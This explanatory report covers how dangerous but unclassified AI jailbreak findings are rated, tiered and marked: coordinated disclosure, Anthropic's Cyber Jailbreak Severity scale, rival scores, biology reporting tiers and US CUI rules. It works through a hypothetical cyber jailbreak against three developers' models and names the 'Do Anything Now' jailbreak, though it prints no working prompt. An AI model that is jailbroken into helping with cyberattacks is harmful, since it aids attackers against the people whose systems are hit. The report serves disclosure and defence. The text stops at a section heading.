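# Restricting disclosure of dangerous but unclassified AI vulnerability findings

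## Which AI findings are dangerous but not classified

An AI vulnerability finding is a recorded test result that shows a flaw or dangerous capability in an AI system. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers produce these findings, mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some findings would help an attacker. Most are not state secrets, and no single rule governs who may see them.

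Much of the testing is red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would so that its defenders learn where it fails. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a branch of a decades-old cybersecurity practice. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the term more broadly for third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. Under either definition, the tester ends up with the prompts, the model's answers, a count of successes, notes on what failed, and usually a report.

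Some of this material is much riskier to spread than the rest. An attacker learns little more from a success rate alone than that an attack exists. Someone with the working prompt may be able to repeat the attack in minutes, without skill. The model's answers can be even more dangerous, since they may contain the instructions that the developer wanted the model to withhold. This kind of danger is called an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit through which large AI developers share safety and security information, uses the term for material that it wants to share within the field but that its *Progress Update* calls "too sensitive to release publicly". But the developer needs the working prompt to reproduce the flaw, and other researchers need it to check the claim, so withholding everything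 has drawbacks too.

### Four kinds of finding

One large group of findings describes ways to bypass safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Safeguards include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unblock only a single request, while those that unblock a whole class of requests are called universal jailbreaks.

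The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It also varies with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The existence of a jailbreak therefore matters less than the class of request it works on, the effort it takes and how reliably it works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

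Dangerous-capability results record what a model can do, whether or not anyone has broken its safeguards, and developers use them to decide how much protection the model needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes company frameworks in which a developer sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. UK AISI's biology results are an example of dangerous-capability findings. In late 2024 its testers saw the first models that could write accurate protocols for scientific experiments, and later work showed that the protocols were feasible in a real laboratory. The institute also found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory work. It published all these results as headline figures. Governments can act on such figures, and they give a would-be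 poisoner almost no help, though the transcripts behind them would give more.

AI products include websites, apps and servers, and these have ordinary security bugs. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes one that the firm Check Point Research found in ChatGPT. The bug was in the application around the model, and it let an attacker get round Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outside connections to protect sensitive data. Security engineers would have recognised this kind of bug twenty years ago, and OpenAI fixed it on its own servers without retraining a model.

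Finally, models now find flaws in other people's software. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who writes that the most advanced models can identify exploitable software vulnerabilities by themselves at unprecedented speed and scale. A flaw in a browser, router or hospital system can endanger the people who run it even if they have never used an AI product. One test can produce two kinds of finding. The flaw concerns the company that makes the software, and the model's ability to find it unaided is a capability result that concerns the model's developer.

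So the kind of finding largely determines who can act on it. The vocabulary does not help much in telling the kinds apart. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" for the broadest category and "incident" for an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers commonly use "hazard", and security professionals use "vulnerability".

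### Why a private laboratory's result is normally unclassified

In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information, and all of them must hold. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories. Finally, the official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates hold original classification authority, and others in government can receive it by written delegation. The subject matter of many AI findings would fit the eight categories, which include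 vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

The condition about ownership and control usually keeps a private laboratory's result from being classified. A company that tests its own model with its own money has produced nothing for the government, and nobody on its staff can classify a document, however alarming the contents. Under the same order, however, a contractor or grantee who produces information that he or she believes needs classifying must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Results can also be classified when the government does the testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process to benchmark the advanced cyber capabilities of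 AI models. About a month earlier, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, had reported a public cyber evaluation from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI had set 285 hacking challenges to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and placed it about eight months behind the leading closed models. One measurement of an ability can therefore be classified while a similar one is public, depending on who made them and under what authority.

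### Between secret and public

Much unclassified material never reaches the public. The June order does not classify the voluntary framework under which developers show their models to the government, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details.

Much of the restriction on disclosing findings comes from contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a tester to reveal specified information, and the White House order provides for nondisclosure requirements when government testers get a model up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Developers also have contracts with each other. In March 2025, member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks),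 threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Terms can differ even within one company. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs a locked-down reporting program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but an open, disclosure-friendly channel for cyber, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The article links the difference to outside pressure after the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

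Administrative labels can also restrict disclosure. The main ones are Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the US government's category for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, and the voluntary Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), whose labels run from RED to CLEAR. Beyond these, only convention limits disclosure, and it has no legal force. Contracts bind only those who sign them, so independent researchers who have signed nothing are largely unrestricted. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

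### How software security handles a flaw

Most people in the field turn to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the software-security convention of reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, then publishing. Its best-known manual comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since it was founded in 1988. CVD delays publication because revealing a flaw before anyone can do anything about it may give attackers the advantage until a remedy is available.

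CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into phases. A finder discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other pending work, and then prepares and tests a fix. Meanwhile, the parties observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they share the finding only with those who need it for the fix. A leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of the flaw and as the embargo goes on, and someone else may find the flaw independently. If attackers are already using the flaw, there is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

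When the fix is ready, the vendor, the finder or both publish an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and what to do about it. It normally carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-23017 is a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, which Spring and Bawa mention because a tiny change in network input could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Many advisories also give a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The organisations that run the product then install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in when several vendors share a flaw or when the finder and the vendor disagree.

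The guide reduces all of this to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what to do in response to the knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported extending the approach to safeguard bypasses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported. However, it fits AI imperfectly because, as Sinha and colleagues stress, many well-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix.

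### A hypothetical case: one jailbreak, three developers

In a hypothetical case, an outside researcher finds a cyber jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets language models to help with cyberattack requests they would normally refuse. It works in 40 of 50 attempts on developer A's model, 22 of 50 on developer B's and 45 of 50 on developer C's. A and B run their models on their own servers. C has released its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run the model. If C issues a corrected version, copies that people have already downloaded will still have the flaw.

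The researcher works for none of the three companies and holds no government contract or grant. Her result, a safeguard bypass, is unclassified, and no secrecy order stops her from posting it tonight. Her position is fairly ordinary. Longpre and colleagues recount that researchers came to them on multiple occasions with flaws that affected several developers, mainly wanting to know where to report them. Often they had to use several separate systems, each of which required different information.

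She has six decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. How dangerous is the finding? Success rates of 80%, 44% and 90% show that the jailbreak works, but not how much an attacker would gain from the help it unlocks.
2. What marking should her report carry? A marking is a label that says who may see a document and how they must handle it, and she needs to choose one before the first copy leaves her computer.
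3. How should she report it to a developer, through which channel, and with how much of the working material in the first message?
4. How long should she stay quiet while the developers work, and when should the others hear of it? A fix at A does nothing for B's users, and C cannot recall its model.
5. Should a government body such as CAISI or AISI receive the finding, and in what form?
6. What should she publish in the end: the prompt, the success rates, a bare notice that the flaw exists, or nothing?

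The order can mislead her because, if she accepts a developer's confidentiality terms to report the jailbreak, she may give up the choice of whether to publish long before she considers it.

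## Judging how dangerous a finding is

Security teams triage findings, or sort them by urgency. For an AI finding, this means judging how much harm it could do and deciding which parts each audience may see. The potential harm affects how fast the developer must act and how closely everyone must hold the details. Cybersecurity now has draft scales for judging severity, and biology has draft tiers for sorting audiences. AI companies played the main role in drafting both.

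### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after a dispute with the US government over a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wants the scale to give developers and governments common terms for how bad a jailbreak is. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing program, and borrows the idea from CVSS scores for software flaws.

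Some bypasses pose little danger. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups and intends Fable 5's classifiers to block two. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for security professionals, but criminals would make the same requests. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and sometimes block benign ones, such as debugging, by mistake. A prompt that gets a harmless request past the classifiers bypasses a safeguard without giving anyone anything dangerous. Anthropic excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) because it publishes those prompts itself.

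Graders score a bypass that matters on four axes. One of these, capability gain, measures how much more the jailbroken model gives an attacker than they could already get from vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and similar resources. Scores run from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model reports twenty flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

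Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or attack types on which a technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Attacks often have several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives an early example of a very broad jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a passage of text that users of the original ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

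Ease of weaponization describes how much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn instructions for a jailbreak into a working attack. Capability gain, by contrast, concerns hacking skill. A jailbreak that greatly helps expert hackers may still need an expert prompter to run it.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the maximum score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

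Graders then add up the four scores and use a table in Anthropic's draft to convert the sum into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public the jailbreak is. The DAN jailbreak worked on nearly everything and anyone could copy it, but it would count as harmless on this scale if the original ChatGPT could give an attacker nothing that a search engine would not.

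The calculated level is also a floor. Graders can use their judgement to raise it but not to lower it. Anthropic gives some reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
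- The jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that provides only a small capability gain but is broad, easy and public may score as high as one that gives expert attackers something new but takes work to use. The zero rule prevents this only in the extreme case.

### Why the same behaviour can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. In each of three hypothetical entries, a jailbroken model finds this same flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could have found it, so the jailbreak rates as more severe. The third is set in the present, when Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

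A CJS level therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak that rates high in spring could rate low by autumn if a rival company releases a stronger model. The lower rating makes some sense for setting priorities, since fixing one jailbreak matters less when attackers can use another model, but it doesn't make a hospital with vulnerable software any safer.

The scale also depends heavily on which tools the grader counts as already available. A grader who compares a jailbroken model with a web search will measure a much larger gain than one who compares it with last month's best downloadable model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that may benefit from common practices across the industry.

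Publication can raise or lower the score. A jailbreak that merely finds a software flaw no longer provides a capability gain once someone has published the flaw and scanners can detect it. Publishing the jailbreak itself increases its discoverability.

### Scoring the jailbreak at developers A, B and C

The researcher's success rates (40 in 50 on A's model, 22 in 50 on B's and 45 in 50 on C's) are mostly relevant to ease of weaponization. In Anthropic's first outline of the criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes many retries and skilled prompting. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with two tries succeeds at least once 96% of the time against A, 69% against B and 99% against C. By this measure, B's model is much less well protected than the 44% success rate per try might suggest.

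The other axes need assumptions about things that she has not yet measured.

| Axis | Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | A's and B's models speed up competent attackers; C's weaker model adds a little to public tools | Middling | Middling | Low |
| Breadth | The same wording works on several unrelated attack tasks | High | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | One prompt, with no adjustment between tasks | High | Fairly high | High |
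| Discoverability | She tells only the developers, and they trust her | Zero | Zero | Zero |

The example scores the axes but does not apply the table that converts their sum into a level. Ranking the models by severity still gives a different order from ranking them by success rate, because the jailbreak works most often on C's model, where it gives an attacker the least. If C's model offered nothing beyond public tools, the finding would be CJS-0 there even with 45 successes in 50 attempts.

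Her definition of success also matters. Suppose she counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, but only ten of the 40 answers from A's model contained working code. The jailbreak would still be reliable, but its capability gain would be lower, because the attacker would have to test and sort the answers. She should run the code, or get someone qualified to run it, before she quantifies the danger.

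C's downloadable model also complicates the baseline for A, because it will help with attacks when jailbroken this way. If a grader counts the jailbroken model as an existing tool, as Developer A would probably prefer, the gain at A shrinks to the difference between the two models. If the grader counts only what C's model does with its safeguards working, the gain at A is larger. Anthropic's first outline includes "other, weaker AI models" among the existing tools but leaves open whether a jailbroken one counts.

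The grader could still raise C's level by judgement. The copies already in circulation arguably fit Anthropic's provision for jailbreaks with no near-term fix.

### What silence does to the score

All three zeros for discoverability depend on the researcher keeping the prompt private. If she posts it, discoverability rises to the maximum score on every model and the level may rise, even though the models haven't changed.

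This makes the score a poor guide to whether she should stay silent. A developer might tell her that the finding is rated only medium and does not need a quick fix, when the rating is medium partly because she has agreed to say nothing. It would help to score each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique were public. The second score shows how bad a leak would be, which she and the developers need to know when they decide how tightly to restrict access to the prompt.

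Scoring a confidential jailbreak at zero is also doubtful when other people could easily find the same technique. Anthropic's wording gives full marks to a jailbreak that is very easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and a jailbreak can be both. The test behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that this will happen often with some models and rarely with others. FAR.AI ran identical attacks on each model and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. When a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, keeping one confidential protects very little, because an attacker can find another that works just as well. But when a systematic search finds none, a single confidential jailbreak may be the only one, and keeping it confidential protects a lot.

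### The Frontier Model Forum's version and a rival score

By early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to it. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the new version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

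It too has four axes, each of which runs from 0 to 3:

| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The jailbroken model performs much like one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and does not adapt | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
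| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds them into a final rating from low to critical. If the researcher publishes her prompt, only the likelihood score changes, so a reader who sees both scores can tell how much of the rating depends on secrecy. The Forum also uses capability gain to set a minimum and maximum for the remaining scores, which limits how much popularity can raise the rating of a trivial jailbreak.

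Tom's Hardware illustrates a score of zero with denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell these as a service, so a model that helps with an ordinary one adds nothing. If the model helped someone build a better attack than those already for sale, the score would be higher. The Forum does not regard a zero as harmless, but it leaves such cases to the platform's usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

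A quite different score comes from 0DIN, which evaluates jailbreaks that researchers find in AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of vendors affected (weighted 25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects to which the tactic can be adapted (30%) and the average fidelity of the output (30%), and multiplies the total by ten. In its worked example, a tactic affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%:

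10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

0DIN's formula has no term for what an attacker gains over existing tools, so a tactic that got every model to repeat the contents of a public textbook could score close to 10, but zero on the CJS scale. The researcher's jailbreak is unusual because it works on the products of three companies, and this raises its 0DIN score. The CJS scale has no axis for that, so she would have to score each model separately.

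### Who does the grading

Researchers who find a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 can submit it to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews it. The company whose safeguard failed therefore has a large say in how the failure is rated, and a low rating spares it an emergency fix and weakens the case for government action. Lowering a level by judgement is against the rules, but the axis scores are judgements too. Capability gain is the easiest score to argue down, because a developer can always look for another tool that does the same job. Anthropic had already argued this way in the Fable 5 dispute, where its own tests showed that weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Such an argument can still be right. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, which criticises Anthropic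 for trying to write the rules for the whole industry, also calls the bypass minor at most, though it admits knowing little about the specifics.

Developers do have better evidence than anyone else. To award the top score for capability gain on the Forum's scale, a grader must compare the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards. For a closed model like A's or B's, usually only the developer can run the version without safeguards. An outside researcher has to estimate the difference, and she also has an interest in a higher rating, which may bring her a larger reward and more attention. The most convincing rating would come from a third party given access by the developer. Failing that, publishing the score for each axis and the baseline used would let others challenge the rating.

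Resilient Cyber accepts the four axes as a reasonable start but doubts that a scale will have much credibility if the rated companies own it. It would rather move the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on application security. OWASP already has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, at version 0.8, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The writer discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so his recommendation is not neutral either. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders, alongside US government bodies and other firms, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

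His more damaging criticism comes from the history of CVSS. For years US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the score did not reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected machine. He cites research finding that prioritising by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced the score-driven deadlines with a decision framework that accounts for more of the circumstances. The CJS scale includes some measure of likelihood, but none of its axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak.

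The axes also don't record what the model is connected to. The same prompt might make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing and make an agent with access to a company's servers delete them. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft advises people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A developer can rate a jailbreak on its model in general, but the companies that build products on the model have to work out what it would mean for them. Resilient Cyber expects that most of them won't do this, as happened with CVSS.

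### Which audience may see which part

A severity level applies to the whole finding, so it does not settle whether the researcher can mention her success rates at a conference or show her method to a colleague. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of an evaluation among three audiences. The Forum based the tiers on expert discussions, and they reflect its member firms' preliminary thinking. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change with the results.

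| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, participants' expertise, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, public benchmark methods and results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks: government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*, in-depth methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, high-level techniques for enhancing the model\* |
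| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

By default, evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard. Within that limit, the Forum asks for a fair amount of openness. For instance, a public report on a benchmark should include a sample question, with any dangerous detail (such as the name of the virus) removed. Experts disagreed about whether to publish techniques for enhancing a model, though many wanted to. The Forum put these techniques in Tier 2, but suggests that evaluators might publish a rough indication of their effort, such as the number of hours they spent.

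The Forum wants evaluators to guard against both information hazards and attention hazards, but does not define the two separately. An information hazard comes from what a person learns, such as a missing step in a laboratory protocol. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something, even if the facts are already available. For example, a report that names one model as both unusually good at producing harmful biological information and poorly protected reveals no method, but it shows an attacker where to start. Deleting the dangerous details addresses the information hazard but does little about the attention hazard. The Forum therefore cautions against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, and some evaluators may prefer to describe their participants or their branch of biology only loosely.

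The Forum's guidance recommends withholding a model's name if the results show an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. It also recommends giving the name if the model is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help, although attackers can reach a public model too. An evaluator who finds such a flaw in a released model, the most worrying case, could therefore cite the Forum for either choice.

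There is also a bias in what reaches the public. Some experts want more openness when an evaluation supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, partly because outsiders need to check such a claim. When the results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful material private and publish only a summary, such as an overall risk level. Each choice is defensible, but together they mean that the public would see detailed evidence mainly when the results are reassuring. The evaluator is often the developer, which has commercial reasons to prefer that arrangement, and the Forum cites both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as grounds for keeping training data in Tier 3. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these reasons explains a particular decision to withhold information.

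The researcher's finding concerns hacking, not biology, but she can sort it the same way. The working prompt and the names of the models it defeats belong in Tier 3. Under Tier 2, she could tell a trusted network that some leading models will help with attacks, without giving the names or the method. Her research question, the number of attempts and her way of counting successes would normally be Tier 1, but the Forum recommends holding back findings that point to an exploitable flaw until the developer has fixed it.

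Tier 3 material can be shared more widely after a fix or after a preset time, for which the Forum suggests 12 months as an example. A and B can meet the first condition, but C cannot, so C's material has to wait for the preset time. But the baseline moves, and at the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for one downloadable model, the help that her jailbreak unlocks today could be freely available before the 12 months are up.

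## Marking a finding

The researcher needs to label a finding before she sends it, so that recipients know whether they may forward it. Her choice of label depends more on whom she did the work for than on how dangerous the finding is. A government contract can bring her under the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). If she works alone, she will normally use the voluntary Traffic Light Protocol (TLP).

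### What counts as Controlled Unclassified Information

US agencies used to invent their own labels for sensitive unclassified papers, often under policies the public could not see. President Obama ordered a single system in Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). The National Archives runs the program through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The detailed rules are in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). A public website, the CUI Registry, lists the approved categories and markings.

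Information has to meet two conditions to be CUI. First, the government, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created the information or hold it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or specifically permit agencies to control that type of information. An official's belief that a document is dangerous does not meet the second condition, and under Part 2002 neither does an agency's general authority or its own risk assessment.

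The definition also excludes information that a private person or company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created or held for one. The researcher's independent report is therefore not CUI, even if her prompt could help someone shut down a hospital. Marking it "CUI" anyway would create no legal duty, and readers might wrongly assume that an agency controlled the report.

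If she sends a copy to an agency, the government possesses that copy, and the agency may designate it as CUI if a law or policy covers it. Her own copy stays outside the CUI program, so she can still publish it unless she has agreed not to. But if the agency sends back its own analysis of the jailbreak, that analysis could be CUI from the start.

### Who designates it, and whom the rules bind

Designating a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) means deciding that it falls into an approved category. Only an "authorized holder", someone the rules permit to designate or handle CUI, can make this decision. An authorized holder can be a contractor, but an executive-branch agency must make or approve the designation. The 2010 order forbids designating information as CUI if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies. Agencies also may not use the marking to hide negligence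 or prevent embarrassment.

Part 2002 binds researchers and companies only through contracts, grants and other agreements with agencies. These agreements must require them to follow the CUI rules and report lapses, and must warn that misuse can bring legal penalties. If an agency has to share CUI with someone who has signed no agreement, it can only strongly encourage them to protect it. A developer could therefore receive a jailbreak marked CUI from an agency and have no contractual duty to keep it private.

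Someone who does have such a contract must keep the material where outsiders cannot see it or overhear people discussing it, and destroy it so that nobody can recover it. Her computers generally have to meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of federal security requirements for private systems that hold CUI.

However, she may share it more widely than the label might suggest. Agencies should encourage access to ordinary CUI when no additional restriction applies and the access serves a "lawful Government purpose", meaning any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal powers. Helping a developer repair a model that an agency uses could well qualify, though a contractor would be wise to get the agency's written agreement first.

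### The category for vulnerabilities

CUI is either Basic or Specified. For CUI Basic, the law behind the category requires protection without specifying how, so the program's standard controls apply. For CUI Specified, the law sets out at least some specific controls, which may be stricter than the standard ones or just different.

The obvious category for an AI vulnerability is Information Systems Vulnerability Information (ISVI), a CUI Basic category. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry describes it as information that could adversely affect information systems if unprotected. An information system is a set of resources organised to collect, process, store or share information, which could include a hosted language model.

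But the legal basis for ISVI is narrower than its description. It rests on 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f), which are part of the law on the security of federal information systems. The US Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity (2025) cites section 3554 for the duty to protect systems that an agency uses or operates, or that others operate for it. A jailbreak of a model that an agency's staff rely on fits ISVI fairly well. If no agency uses the model, it is much less clear that these sections apply, and the rule about significant doubt would favour leaving the finding unmarked.

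The Department of Homeland Security has a separate vulnerability category. Its National Archives entry covers details of the department's internal networks, and technology whose release could hinder the department's objectives. The category would be relevant if the researcher tested an assistant built into those networks, but not for most commercial models.

### Limiting who may receive CUI

An agency can narrow the audience with a limited dissemination control, an extra marking that it must choose from the National Archives' *CUI Registry*. The controls that matter most for AI findings are these:

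| Marking | Who may receive the information | What it would mean for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Employees of executive-branch agencies and members of the armed forces | The developer cannot see it |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus federal contractors for the purposes of their contracts | A developer can see it only if it has a relevant contract |
| NOCON | Other eligible recipients, such as state and local employees, but no federal contractors | A developer that sells to the government cannot see it |
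| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign organisations or non-US citizens | UK AISI cannot see it, and neither can a US developer's foreign engineers |
| REL TO, followed by a list | The named foreign countries or international organisations | The agency can include Britain |
| DISPLAY ONLY, followed by a list | The same kinds of recipient, who may look but not keep a copy | A British official can read the prompt but not take it home |
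| DL ONLY | Only the people and organisations on an attached list | The agency can name the one team that has to fix the flaw |

DL ONLY seems the best fit for a vulnerability that needs fixing, because the agency can name exactly who needs the details. NOFORN or FED ONLY could keep the finding from the engineers who have to repair the model.

Only the designating agency may apply these controls. A contractor who wants one must ask the agency, and anyone who still has significant doubt about whether a control is appropriate after checking the agency's policy should not apply it.

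### The banner line and the end of control

Every page that contains CUI carries a banner at the top. It begins with either "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", which mean the same thing. Training slides from ISOO (2021) show how to add a category after a double slash, with a single slash between categories if there are several. Any limited dissemination control comes last. A jailbreak report could carry any of these banners:

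- **CUI** is enough for a Basic category such as ISVI.
- **CUI//ISVI** names the category, which is optional for Basic information unless the agency insists.
- **CUI//ISVI//FEDCON** also limits the report to federal employees and contractors.

A Specified category must appear in the banner with the prefix "SP-". *CUI Quick Marking Tips* explains that this prefix does not belong on Basic categories. The first page must also identify the agency that designated the information, for instance in a line beginning "Controlled by".

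The banner covers the whole document, even if only one paragraph contains anything dangerous. Part 2002 encourages agencies to avoid this problem by marking each portion separately. The paragraph with the working prompt would then be CUI, and the one describing the research question might not be. The author would mark both so that readers do not have to guess about the second.

Where feasible, the agency must also give a date or event that ends the control. Any authorised holder must be able to verify the event without special access. "When developer A publishes an advisory" is therefore better than "when developer A has fixed the flaw", which only A may be able to confirm. For developer C, a date is safer, since a repair may never reach the downloaded copies.

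Agencies should lift controls as soon as practicable, and any authorised holder can ask them to. Lifting controls ends only the special handling, so the author may still need permission to publish. Controls continue to apply after a leak, so a contractor would still have to protect her copy of a controlled prompt even if someone had posted it on social media.

A holder who thinks a designation is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if she prefers, and the agency must give her a timetable and let her make her case. She should keep following the marking while the challenge is pending. ISOO can arbitrate if the dispute continues, and an appeal can in theory go as far as the President. In 2026, ISOO began publishing new instructions on CUI in the same series as those on classified information, but the older CUI notices remain in effect.

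### The Traffic Light Protocol

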